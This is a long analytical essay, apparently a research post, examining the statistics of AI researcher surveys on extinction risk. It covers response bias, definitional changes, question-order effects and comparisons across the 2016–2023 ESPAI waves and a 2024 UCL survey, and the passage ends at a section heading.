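Her evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the questionnaire explained as a particular interest in the subject. Even if all of them had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and AI Impacts had excluded them, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given it at least that chance. The share giving it at least a 10% chance would have dropped from 38% to 31%. People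 with a particular interest in the subject therefore can't alone explain the 5% median.

Grace also looked at respondents who had thought about the matter "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median answer to the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median was 9% among people who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal". People who have barely considered the danger are unlikely to take a survey to warn others about it.

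This is Grace's best argument, and it deals well with the concern about enthusiasts, but it can't account for sceptics who didn't reply. Finding the subject silly may lead a researcher both to give it little thought and to delete the email. The people who had thought little about it and still replied may be the ones who found it at least mildly interesting.

The published results on prior thought also appear to contain a mistake. A table in the paper by Grace and colleagues shows that 34% of the 621 people who had thought little, and 71% of the 1,113 who had thought a lot, put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome. Those figures can't be reconciled with the 38% for all respondents. The two groups would account for about 1,000 of the roughly 1,030 respondents who gave at least 10%, leaving fewer than 30 among the 970 or so people in the middle. Another table in the paper puts the median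 for those who had thought more at 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%.

For people who had thought a lot, the table gives 41% for extremely good outcomes and 71% for extremely bad ones, but these two numbers may be swapped. If the 41% belongs to the bad outcomes, the two groups average 38.5%, and the people in the middle come out at about 37%, between the other two groups. The order of the medians also fits a swap, since those who had thought more gave a slightly higher median to extremely good outcomes. A swap would also require "more than 10%" to mean "at least 10%", as it does elsewhere in the paper. Anyone quoting either the 71% or the 41% should check the anonymised answers first.

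If the 34% figure for people who had thought little is correct, excluding everyone with more than a passing interest lowers the 10% share by only four points.

### How strong the selection would have to be

The selection ratio makes it possible to put numbers on the disagreement. It measures how many times as likely a concerned researcher is to answer the survey as an unconcerned one. If a share p of all researchers is concerned and the ratio is r, the share among respondents will be

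s = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

Solving this for p gives the true share in terms of the published one:

p = s / (s + r(1 − s))

The formula in effect counts each unconcerned respondent r times, to make up for similar people who didn't reply. It doesn't include the overall response rate, so a ratio of 2 would distort the result equally at a response rate of 15% or 60%. That ratio would be harder to reach at 60%, because at most 100% of the concerned researchers can answer.

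The next table applies the formula to three results from 2023. "Concerned" means giving the answer at the top of the column. The first row shows the published figures.

| Selection ratio | Extremely bad, at least 10% | Extremely bad, at least 5% | Extinction through loss of control, at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 38% | 58% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 48% | 41% |
| 2 | 23% | 41% | 34% |
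| 3 | 17% | 31% | 26% |
| 0.67 (concerned people reply less) | 48% | 67% | 61% |

On the forum, lilly didn't estimate the size of the bias she suspected. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that if concerned researchers were three times as likely as others to answer, a published 40% would really be about 20%. He found a ratio of 3 implausibly large and would be surprised even by 2. The invitation described a survey about progress in AI, and he saw no obvious way for opinions about risk to have such a strong effect on who replied.

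He also argued from how many things influence the decision to take a survey. People reply or don't because of their workload, their age, their need for $50, their feelings about questionnaires and much else. If a trait as loosely connected to the decision as an opinion about AI risk could double the response rate, many other traits should be able to do so too, and so many large effects could hardly exist side by side. (Statisticians call this the piranha problem, after fish that would eat each other if too many shared a tank.)

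Christiano noted that the largest demographic differences in response rates, such as the one between academia and industry, were about 1.5 to 1. He expected people's opinions to affect their response rates by about that much at most, in either direction, so a published 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

The demographic differences may be a little larger than he thought. Suppose that 30% of nonrespondents work in industry. If industry researchers are 61% as common among respondents, they make up about 18% of respondents. At a response rate of 15%, a researcher outside industry would then be about 1.8 times as likely to reply as one in industry, so a selection ratio near 2 is plausible in this survey. But it is reasonable to expect opinion to have a weaker effect than employer, because a researcher's employer affects how busy she is and how much $50 means to her, and her view of extinction doesn't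 affect either.

Christiano is probably right that the ratio isn't 3, but even the modest selection he considers ordinary would be enough to change the most famous result, the number that newspapers quote. On the value question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If the ratio were about 1.4, the share among all researchers would be only half, and if it were any higher, their median would be below 5%.

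The headline figure would change more than the estimate of what researchers believe. At a ratio of 1.5, 48% of researchers would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and the median would be whichever answer is common just below 5%, perhaps 2% or 3%. The share giving at least a 10% chance is a more reliable description of the field, because at the same ratio it would still be 29%, which is a lot of researchers. The claim about "half of AI researchers" is not reliable, because it rests on 51% of respondents, and almost any overrepresentation of concerned people would mean the true share is below half.

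The ratio is more likely to be above 1 than below it, because safety researchers who make sure they are invited and sceptics who refuse on principle both raise it, and nobody has identified a comparable group of worried people who stay away. A ratio between 1 and 1.5 seems plausible, but this is only a guess.

AI Impacts could measure the effect by offering some people much more money. Lilly proposed inviting about 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering them $100 each. If 30% replied, the rewards would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $139,000 it would take to pay the 2,778 respondents $50 each. If the better-paid group had the same 10% share as the others, the extra people it brought in would be no less worried, and strong selection would be hard to believe. With 1,200 answers, the standard error of the comparison would be about 1.7 percentage points.

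Grace replied that she had already tried $100 and that, if anything, it lowered the response rate. Lilly doubted that the drop was statistically significant, and it would be odd for more money to discourage people from responding. In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts now suggests paying some respondents far more than $50 to estimate the bias. The 2023 pilot was a small version of this test, because the answers that the paid and unpaid groups gave before everyone was offered the reward can be compared. But if about 100 people in each group had replied by then, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 7 percentage points, so the comparison could detect only extreme selection.

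An easier check would be to compare people who answered the first email with people who answered only after three or four reminders. The late respondents almost didn't reply, so if they were clearly less worried than the early ones, the people who never replied would probably be even less worried.

Christiano added that selection does less harm when a survey tracks how a community's views change, which is true as long as the ratio stays steady. Respondents differed from nonrespondents in similar ways in 2016, 2019 and 2023, which suggests that some of the reasons for not replying stayed the same. But AI Impacts has changed its payments and emails, and its survey, which few researchers had heard of in 2016, was famous by the end of 2023. The ratio for opinions about risk could therefore have shifted without any sign of it in the demographics.

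## The 2019 survey that gave a median of 2 percent

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If these figures track opinion, researchers' worry fell by more than half in three years and then returned to its earlier level.

| Outcome | Median 2016 | Median 2019 | Median 2022 | Mean 2016 | Mean 2019 | Mean 2022 |
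|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 27% | about 31% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 20% | 30% | about 28% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 15% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 7% | 14% |

The mean for an extremely bad outcome fell much less than the median, from 9% to 7%, and then doubled. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that worry fell. They describe the 2019 answers as consistent with those of 2016, and they base this on a score for each respondent,

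score = 2p₁ + p₂ − p₄ − 2p₅

where p₁ is the probability of an extremely good outcome and p₅ that of an extremely bad one. The average score rose from 0.52 to about 0.6, and luck alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twelve. (The two means marked "about" in the table are worked out from this score and could be off by a few points.)

### A less capable machine

The wording of the value question hardly changed. AI Impacts asked about the impact "on humanity" in 2016, and Zhang and colleagues asked about the impact "for humanity". But respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, and in 2019 most of them got a new definition of it.

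The 2019 survey used a new definition of "human-level" machine intelligence, which requires that machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. The tasks come from O*NET, a database of what current occupations involve. ESPAI's definition of HLMI requires machines to do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers.

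A machine that still fails at up to a tenth of all tasks leaves people with some work and perhaps some control. A researcher could reasonably think it less likely to lead to catastrophe without being any less worried about the more capable kind. Others may have expected the more capable kind to follow soon, so the definition would not have affected their answer.

In 2016 respondents forecast when narrow tasks would become feasible for a leading lab, and in 2019 they forecast when somebody would have achieved them and made the result public. The 2019 condition is harder to meet, so it should have produced later dates. Yet 13 of the 18 tasks in both surveys got earlier dates, and the date for a *New York Times* bestseller written by AI moved about 25 years earlier. The new wording can't explain those shifts, although only one of the team's two statistical tests found them larger than chance.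 For the value question, though, the easier definition probably lowers the probability given to an extremely bad outcome, so it could explain why that probability fell.

The easier definition should also have made the forecast date for HLMI earlier. But the date barely changed, so researchers in 2019 may have expected somewhat slower progress than those in 2016.

### Other differences between the surveys

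The questions around the value question also changed. In 2016, according to Grace and colleagues, it came after questions about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly become far better than people at everything. The 2019 survey covered forecasts, immigration and a long list of policy issues. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the policy part, which asked about surveillance, biased hiring software and autonomous weapons. Neither of the team's papers gives the order of the parts, so nobody outside the team can tell what respondents had been asked just before the value question.

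Differences in who took part look less important. The 2019 team offered one respondent in ten a $250 gift card, while the 2016 team offered a financial reward for finishing. The 2019 survey took about 17 minutes and the 2016 survey 12. The response rate was 21% in 2016 and between 17% and 20% in 2019, depending on whether the 524 respondents include people recontacted from 2016. The two papers differ on this. About four fifths of respondents worked in academia in both years. The share who had studied in Asia rose from about a third to 39%. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates for extinction than others did, so this change should have raised the 2019 figure.

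More people may have missed the value question in 2019 than in 2022. A technical error removed some questions from part of the 2019 survey, and the team sent out a corrected version in March 2020. Between 29% and 42% of the 524 respondents did not answer the value question, again depending on who is counted in the 524, compared with 24% in 2022.

The median was calculated the same way in both years. Zhang and colleagues used a new method to combine forecasts of dates, but the 2 percent is an ordinary median.

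### How a median gets from 5% to 2%

Very few people have to change their answers for the median to drop from 5% to 2%. Here are the answers of 100 imaginary researchers in two surveys:

| Answer | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 25 |
| 1% | 12 | 12 |
| 2% | 8 | 14 |
| 5% | 20 | 14 |
| 10% | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| **Median** | **5%** | **2%** |
| **Mean** | **7.8%** | **7.6%** |
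| **10% share** | **35%** | **35%** |

Six people moved from 5% to 2%, and nobody else changed. The first column is close to real answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that about 42% of respondents answered below 5% and 38% answered 10% or more.

A gap of six percentage points could also be due to chance. With 355 answers in 2016 and 373 in 2019, the standard error of the difference between two shares near one half is 3.7 points, so chance would produce a gap of six points or more about one time in ten. Chance becomes a poor explanation only if fewer than about 43% of the 2016 respondents answered below 5%. Grace has published a chart of every 2016 answer, so AI Impacts could easily count how many were below 5%.

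The drop in the mean is equally inconclusive. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is a guess, the standard error of the difference would be 1.1 points. The reported fall is two points, but the unrounded fall could be anywhere from one to three.

People may also have entered their answers differently in 2019. All the medians from 2016 and 2022 are multiples of five, but three of those from 2019 are 27%, 16% and 2%. Since 373 is odd, each 2019 median is somebody's actual answer, and few people type 27 or 16 unprompted. They might well land on such a number by dragging a slider. Zhang and colleagues used sliders elsewhere in the survey, though they don't say whether they did here. Someone who would have typed 5 out of habit might stop a slider at 2 or 3. This evidence is weak, because anyone who puts 3% on one outcome needs another unrounded number to reach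 100%.

### The researchers who answered in both years

Zhang and colleagues recontacted people who had responded to the 2016 survey. Of these, 84 replied, and 68 answered the value question in both years. They saw the original definition of HLMI again, so a change in their answers can't be due to a new definition or a different group of people.

Their average score barely changed, from 0.478 in 2016 to 0.472 in 2019. The rise in the overall score therefore came from the newly contacted researchers, who averaged 0.63. That is about two standard errors above the full 2016 sample's average of 0.52, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. But these researchers were new to the survey and were also given a new definition, and the data can't separate the effects of the two.

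Zhang and colleagues compared the scores under the two definitions, found no statistically significant difference, and combined the answers. With a standard error of 0.10, though, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.35 lower under the old definition to 0.05 higher. A gap of 0.1 would account for the whole change since 2016. The team also didn't assign the definitions at random, since everyone from 2016 got the old one.

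The published results for the 68 people can't show whether the fall from 5% to 2% was real. The team has their individual risk answers from both years but has published only the average score, which can stay the same when the risk answers change. For example, a person's score doesn't change if they move three percentage points from "extremely bad" to "neutral" and three from "extremely good" to "neutral". Even if all 68 had moved three points from "extremely bad" to "neutral" and changed nothing else, the average score would have risen by only 0.06. The standard error of the change was 0.092, so a rise that small would probably not have been detected.

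The standard error also indicates how much individual answers changed. Multiplying it by the square root of 68 gives the standard deviation of one person's change, about 0.76. That is slightly more than the spread between different people in 2016, which was about 0.71. Many of the 68 must have given quite different answers the second time, with increases and decreases cancelling out. Some had presumably changed their minds, and others may never have had a settled number to report.

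The other weakness is dropout, which removed four fifths of the 2016 respondents from this comparison. Among those who replied again, 14% had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. The 68 who replied again had scored close to the overall average in 2016, so they weren't unusually hopeful or gloomy to begin with. The change could still be biased, because a researcher who had come to find the subject silly by 2019 would have had less reason to take a second survey about it.

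The panel also pushed its date for HLMI back by 14 years, but that result deserves even more caution. Of the 49 people with usable forecasts, 27 named a number of years for each probability, and their median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40. The later date came from the other 22, whose median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%.

### Which explanation fits best

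The 2% median most likely exaggerates a small difference in the answers. The new definition probably contributed, and chance and the way people entered their numbers may have too. Worry may have fallen modestly, but there is no good evidence that it fell by more than half.

Another question from the same surveys gives a little more reason to doubt that worry fell in 2019. That year, 68% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 47% in 2016. Zhang and colleagues warn that they had changed the definition of safety research. Theirs was about making systems robust and trustworthy, which is easier to support than a definition that mentions existential risk. But AI Impacts went back to the 2016 definition in 2022 and got 69%. Support for safety research therefore doesn't seem to have dipped in 2019, as it might have if worry had fallen.

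The 2019 team promised respondents privacy and can't release their individual answers. It could still publish the 10% share and the share below 5% for each definition, and how the 68 people's answers for an extremely bad outcome changed. The unpublished answers from AI Impacts' 2022 panel could also help, because some of that questionnaire's questions matched those of Zhang and colleagues.

A new experiment would best isolate the effect of the definition. If AI Impacts gave each definition to 400 randomly chosen respondents, it could detect a difference of about seven percentage points in the share who answer below 5%.

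### What changed between 2016 and 2022

The 2016 and 2022 waves are easier to compare because AI Impacts used the same definition, value question and two conferences for both. The most striking change in the medians was the drop in the probability of an extremely good outcome, from 20% to 10%.

The mean fell only from 27% to 24%. If the standard deviation was around 27 points, that drop is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it. Here too, the median is among popular round numbers, and few people choose anything between 10% and 20%. If one respondent in twenty answers 15%, the median could halve when the share answering 10% or less rises by just over five percentage points.

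The median probability of an extremely bad outcome did not reflect a larger change among the most pessimistic respondents. Grace (2023) thought the most notable difference between the two waves was that the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%.

The 2019 team's score, applied to the means from both waves, is 0.52 for 2016 and 0.29 for 2022. The drop is more than four standard errors, even allowing for a wider spread of opinion in 2022, so the 2022 respondents really were gloomier. Nearly half of the drop comes from the higher probability of extremely bad outcomes, and about a quarter from the lower probability of extremely good ones.

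Neither luck nor wording explains this well. A change in who replied could explain part of it, since some of the 2022 invitations carried the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But for that change alone to turn 3% into 9%, the selection ratio for these very worried researchers would need to be about three times as high in 2022 as in 2016. Newcomers are a more plausible source, given how fast the two conferences grew.

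## The fall in reported risk between 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts asked the value question in the same words in 2022 and 2023, with the same definition of HLMI, and only about fourteen months separated the two waves. Yet the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% of 559 to 38% of 2,704. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.48 × 0.52/559 + 0.38 × 0.62/2,704) ≈ 0.023

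or 2.3 percentage points. The ten-point fall is about 4.3 times that, and luck alone would produce a gap so large less than once in 50,000 comparisons. Something other than chance changed.

The results that AI Impacts published for 2022 and AI Impacts published for 2023 show where the probability went:

| Outcome | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
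| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 20% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% |

Respondents in 2023 gave higher probabilities to all three middle outcomes, including "on balance bad". The combined probability of the two bad outcomes fell only from 31% to 27%, so respondents thought harm nearly as likely as before but expected it to be milder.

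Most of the fall in the mean came from a drop in high answers. If ten respondents in every hundred had moved from 10% to 5%, the share answering 10% would have dropped by ten points, but the mean by only half a point. The mean dropped by five points, so many of the very high answers must have disappeared. In 2022, 9% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues report in their preprint that only one in ten gave it at least a 25% chance in 2023.

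The mean was also 9% in 2016, so 2022 is the odd one out. A good explanation of the fall should fit that too.

### Respondents who left before the question

Respondents were more likely to quit partway in 2022, when 536 of 738 (73%) finished the survey, than in 2023, when 2,650 of 2,778 (95%) did. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the organisers put the median time at about 15 minutes in 2022 and 16 in 2023. People who had taken an earlier survey got a slightly longer version in 2022, which may have led a few of them to quit. In 2023, respondents apparently couldn't continue without answering the value question, and everyone who saw it answered.

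If the people who left the 2022 survey early were less worried than those who stayed, the 48% was too high. Grace and colleagues write that all participants received the value question, and the 2022 questionnaire shows no alternative to it at that step. If all 738 respondents in 2022 were meant to receive it, 179 answers are missing from that year, compared with 74 from 2023. The lowest possible share of answers at 10% or more comes from counting every missing answer as below 10%, and the highest comes from counting them all as 10% or more.

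| Wave | Published share | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48% | 36% | 61% |
| 2023 | 38% | 37% | 40% |

The ranges overlap, so missing answers could explain the whole fall, but only under an extreme assumption. For the 2022 share to have really been 38%, only about 12 of the 179 people whose answers are missing (7%) could have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 48% of those who answered.

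Many of the 179 probably never saw the question. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it. If that holds for 2022 as well as 2023, at most about 620 people saw the value question, so at least about 117 of the missing 179 had already left. According to the AI Impacts questionnaire, they had by then been asked when machines will match humans and whether progress will then speed up dramatically, but nothing about extinction. A sceptic might still have left because the talk of vastly superhuman machines seemed silly, but people also leave surveys for unrelated reasons, such as a phone call.

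If the 117 held the same views as those who answered, and the other 62 left because of the value question and would all have answered below 10%, the 2022 share would be 44%, still six points above the 2023 figure.

Dropout explains the change in the mean even less well. If all 179 participants who dropped out had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still higher than 2023's 9%. In 2016 about a quarter of participants also left before the value question, yet the mean was 9%, so a high dropout rate evidently doesn't raise the mean to 14% by itself.

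Many of the people who left the 2022 survey partway through had already forecast when HLMI would arrive. Anyone with the anonymised answers could also check whether those who left expected it much later than those who stayed.

### A different mix of people answering

The selection ratio can cover both people who never replied and people who left early, if it measures how much more likely a concerned researcher was to answer the value question at all. Rearranging the earlier formula, with p for the true share of concerned researchers, s for the published share and r for the ratio, gives

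s/(1 − s) = r × p/(1 − p)

If nobody changed their mind, p is the same in both years and cancels when the equation for 2022 is divided by the one for 2023:

r₂₀₂₂/r₂₀₂₃ = (0.48/0.52)/(0.38/0.62) ≈ 1.5

So the ratio must have been about 1.5 times as high in 2022 as in 2023, whatever the true share is. If it fell from 1.5 to 1, then 38% of researchers were concerned in both years. If it fell from 1 to 0.67, then 48% were.

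It helps to see what this means for the people AI Impacts contacted:

| Share of everyone contacted | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered 10% or more | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Answered less than 10% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| Didn't answer the question | 86.9% | 85.4% |

If opinion did not change between the surveys, unconcerned researchers became a third more likely to answer and concerned researchers slightly less likely. The $50 reward could explain the increase among unconcerned researchers, if the terms in 2022 were less attractive, because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to start and finish the survey. The emails might explain the decrease among concerned researchers, since some in 2022 carried the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's logo, while those in 2023 gave the organisers' affiliations as Oxford, Bonn and AI Impacts.

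But by October 2023 AI risk was in the news and the survey was well known, which should have made concerned researchers more willing to take part. A factor of 1.5 is also about as large as the whole effect that Paul Christiano thought opinion was likely to have on who replied to a single survey. It seems possible but unlikely that the ratio changed by that much in fourteen months.

The four added publication venues could also have changed the mix of respondents, but for this to explain the whole fall, the share of their authors who were concerned would have to be only about 24%.

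### The same respondents on extinction

The answers on extinction can test all of these explanations. Nearly every respondent in 2023 answered an extinction question as well as the value question, so if the sample simply contained fewer worried people, the extinction answers should have fallen too.

Answers to extinction questions 1 and 2 hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. The mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% on question 1 and from 20.5% to 19.4% on question 2, and neither median changed. In both years, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points on question 1 and 29 on question 2.

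The 2022 samples were small, so the surveys could have missed a fall on questions 1 and 2. The mean on the value question fell by more than a third. The same proportional fall would have taken question 1 to about 10% and question 2 to about 13%. The 2023 results are 3.2 and 2.7 standard errors above those figures. Combining the two questions, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a change of −0.2 points with a standard error of 1.5. A small fall is still possible, but a fall of five points would be hard to miss.

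The 10% share on question 2 supports the same conclusion. It was 50% in 2022 and 51% in 2023, whereas a drop in the selection ratio by a factor of 1.5 should have lowered it to about 40%.

This result also counts against the explanation that researchers became less worried, because people who are less worried about advanced AI should give lower numbers on both kinds of question.

It is barely possible to reconcile the two results without assuming an error in the survey. Only the value question assumes that HLMI will exist, so if researchers came to think HLMI less dangerous but more likely to arrive, the two changes could cancel out in the extinction answers. They did bring their forecasts for HLMI forward by 13 years. But to offset a fall from 14% to 9% completely, the chance of HLMI ever arriving would have to rise by a factor of about 1.5, for example from 64% to 100%. Some respondents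 may have changed their estimates that much, but the average respondent surely did not.

### Other signs of worry

Several events between the two waves might have changed researchers' minds. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. In 2023 many researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and another calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These events could have raised or lowered researchers' concern. Rapid progress may have frightened some of them, while daily use of a helpful chatbot may have reassured others. Some may also have reported less concern because the publicity irritated them.

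Several other questions in both waves bear on whether researchers take the danger seriously:

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Society should give AI safety research more or much more priority | 68% | 70% |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | 58% | 54% |
| Russell's problem is among the most important in the field | 21% | 13% |
| Working on it today is more or much more valuable than working on other AI problems | 27% | 31% |
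| Concerns about AI risk are due to misunderstandings to a large extent or almost entirely | 59% | 55% |

The first row is the most useful because the question is short and goes back to 2016. Support for more safety research rose from 49% of 167 respondents that year to 68% of 263 in 2022, or by about four standard errors. In 2023 it was 70% of 1,329, a change well within the standard error of three points. The share giving the strongest answer, "much more", rose similarly, from 14% to 33% and then 34%.

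AI Impacts changed this question slightly in 2023, giving half the respondents an extra example of safety research, work on bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues compared the two halves' answers and found no significant difference, so the new example can't have hidden a fall in support.

Support can stay the same while opinions change, however, because respondents judge whether safety should have more priority than it has at the time. Governments and companies were paying more attention to safety by October 2023 than in mid-2022, so a researcher who wanted a fixed amount of safety work should have become less likely to answer "more". The steady 70% therefore suggests that researchers wanted at least as much safety work as before.

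Russell's problem is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal will give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted. The share of respondents who put it among the field's most important problems fell by eight points between 2022 and 2023. If about 260 people answered in 2022, as with the question on safety research, that drop is about three standard errors. But the share who dismissed the problem as unreal or unimportant also fell, from 18% to 14%, so answers moved away from both extremes, as they did on the value question. More people in 2023 also thought the problem especially valuable to work on now.

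The share of respondents who attributed other people's fears largely to misunderstandings of AI research fell by four percentage points, so they did not become more dismissive of those fears either.

The value question shows a large fall in worry and one answer about Russell's problem shows a smaller one, but the extinction questions and support for safety research show no fall. A general loss of worry large enough to produce the ten-point drop should have shown up more clearly in the other measures. A smaller loss, perhaps a third or half as large, could fit most of the results.

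### What respondents read before the value question

One remaining explanation could lower the answers to the value question without touching the others. AI Impacts changed the questions that came before it.

Earlier questions can have a large effect on answers to later ones. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in reporters from Communist countries. The share who said yes was 36% when this question came first and 73% when it came just after one about whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters. Having demanded access for their own reporters, many people felt it was only fair to allow the same to the other side, which they could do without changing their general opinion of Communism.

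The numbered steps in the 2022 questionnaire show the order of its questions. Respondents forecast HLMI or the automation of jobs, then considered an intelligence explosion, then reached the value question at step 3 of 7. The extinction questions came after step 6, which was about safety.

In 2023 the value question was again third, and the extinction questions were again near the end. But AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that half of the respondents had just rated how much concern various AI risks deserve, before the survey mentioned extinction. The eleven risks included deepfakes, inequality, biased hiring and authoritarian control. The *FAQ* calls these everyday risks, and most are, but one was a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe.

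This list could have raised or lowered the probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome. The item about catastrophe might have made such an outcome easier to imagine. But someone who had just spent two minutes on deepfakes and job losses would have had moderate harms in mind, and might have moved some probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad". Most respondents had also already expressed worry in the list, where 86% called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. The averages fit this second possibility, since the probability of "on balance bad" rose a little and that of "extremely bad" fell a lot.

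Another change, to the questions about an intelligence explosion, affected more people. These questions describe machines vastly better than humans at every profession. In 2022 the survey's 738 respondents gave 1,096 answers to them, so many people must have answered more than one. In 2023 the 2,778 respondents gave only 879 answers, so at most about a third can have read one of these questions just before the value question, wherever AI Impacts placed them that year. Thinking about vastly superhuman machines probably makes extreme outcomes seem more likely, so without that prompt people may have chosen milder ones.

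The value question also followed the intelligence explosion questions in 2016, when the mean for an extremely bad outcome was only 9%, so the old order can explain the 14% in 2022 only if researchers had also become more worried since 2016. They may well have, since support for safety research rose sharply over those six years and stayed high in 2023, and the extinction answers stayed high too. Worry may therefore have risen between 2016 and 2022 and lasted, while the new order lowered the answers to the value question in 2023. This fits more of the results than a rise in worry followed by an equal fall, but it depends on an order effect that nobody has yet demonstrated in this survey.

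The effect of the list is easy to measure because AI Impacts chose at random who would see it. Only half of the respondents saw the list, so to explain the whole fall, it would need to have lowered the 10% share by 20 points, from 48% among those who didn't see it to 28% among those who did. That would be a very large effect for such a list. With about 1,350 people in each half, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, so even an effect of five or six points would show up clearly.

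Grace and colleagues don't report this comparison in their paper, but anyone could make it from the anonymised answers. The half who didn't see the list are also more comparable with the 2022 respondents, though they may have answered other new questions by that point. If the share of them who gave at least a 10% chance is well above 38%, the change in the questionnaire caused part of the published fall. If it is also about 38%, the list had no effect, and the next step is to test whether leaving out the intelligence explosion questions did. AI Impacts could test this in a future wave by asking those questions before the value question for a random half of respondents and after it for the rest.

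## Surveys by other teams and results since 2023

ESPAI has no published results after 2023, so it can't yet show whether the lower answers to the value question lasted. Other teams have surveyed AI researchers since then, but hardly any asked the same question of the same kind of people, so most of their figures can't be used to extend ESPAI's results.

### The unpublished 2024 wave

In the *FAQ* that AI Impacts posted on 31 October 2025, Grace wrote that the results of the 2024 wave were "coming soon", but they do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. She also defends publishing ahead of peer review there, because AI survey results are "much more interesting sooner than later". She is right, and this applies to the 2024 answers too, since they can't show what researchers think after two more years of rapid progress.

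They could still provide the best measure of change in the series. According to AI Impacts, the four surveys are very similar. If the 2024 wave kept the same six venues and the same order of questions, a comparison with 2023 would avoid two of the changes that make the fall from 2022 to 2023 so hard to interpret. It would also be more precise. With as many answers to the value question as in 2023, and a 10% share still near 38%, the standard error of the change would be

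√(2 × 0.38 × 0.62/2,704) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the previous comparison. A shift of three points would then be hard to put down to chance.

The 2024 results wouldn't show why the share fell in 2023, though. Another figure near 38% would fit equally well with a lasting drop in worry or a lasting effect of the new question order.

Grace has released a small detail about who took part. Four people mentioned her first name in their written comments in 2024, and two of them wrote that they were familiar with her. Four is a tiny number when tens of thousands were invited, but most people who recognise an organiser's name have no reason to mention it.

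### A larger survey with a lower response rate

The biggest survey of AI researchers since 2023 comes from University College London (UCL). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analyse 4,260 responses, about 50% more than ESPAI received in 2023. The team published a first report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Respondents answered between 20 June and 22 July 2024, about 20 months before the paper came out in March 2026.

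The team built its list from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. It collected 43,325 articles posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and found 165,226 authors. It emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, sent two reminders, and offered no payment.

This list covers a wider group than ESPAI's. It includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI, and a quarter of respondents did not describe their job as mostly involving AI. This difference alone could have led respondents to answer differently in the two surveys, even if the questions had been identical.

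Grace, who runs the rival survey, argues in the *FAQ* that the UCL methods were worse in most respects. She puts the response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because the higher one counts everyone who started the survey and the lower one counts only the responses the team analysed. The table gives both surveys' response rates as a share of all addresses emailed, including those that bounced.

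| | ESPAI 2023 | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses emailed | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (14%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI leads on every row, by a factor of two to three. Grace also objects that the UCL team discarded a fifth of the completed surveys. The 2026 paper explains that the analysis includes only people who finished the survey and had ticked "yes" on a consent form, though it is odd that so many would finish without ticking it. Her complaint that the choice of researchers wasn't transparent no longer holds, because the paper describes the selection in detail.

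O'Donovan and colleagues, in turn, write that ESPAI's framing undermines the value of its findings, because it treats researchers as having special access to the future and leaves them no room to describe the risks in their own terms. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs ESPAI. Each team has a stake in the other being wrong. Grace's objections are about who answered the UCL survey, while the UCL team's are about what ESPAI asked.

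### The greatest worry of 3,718 researchers

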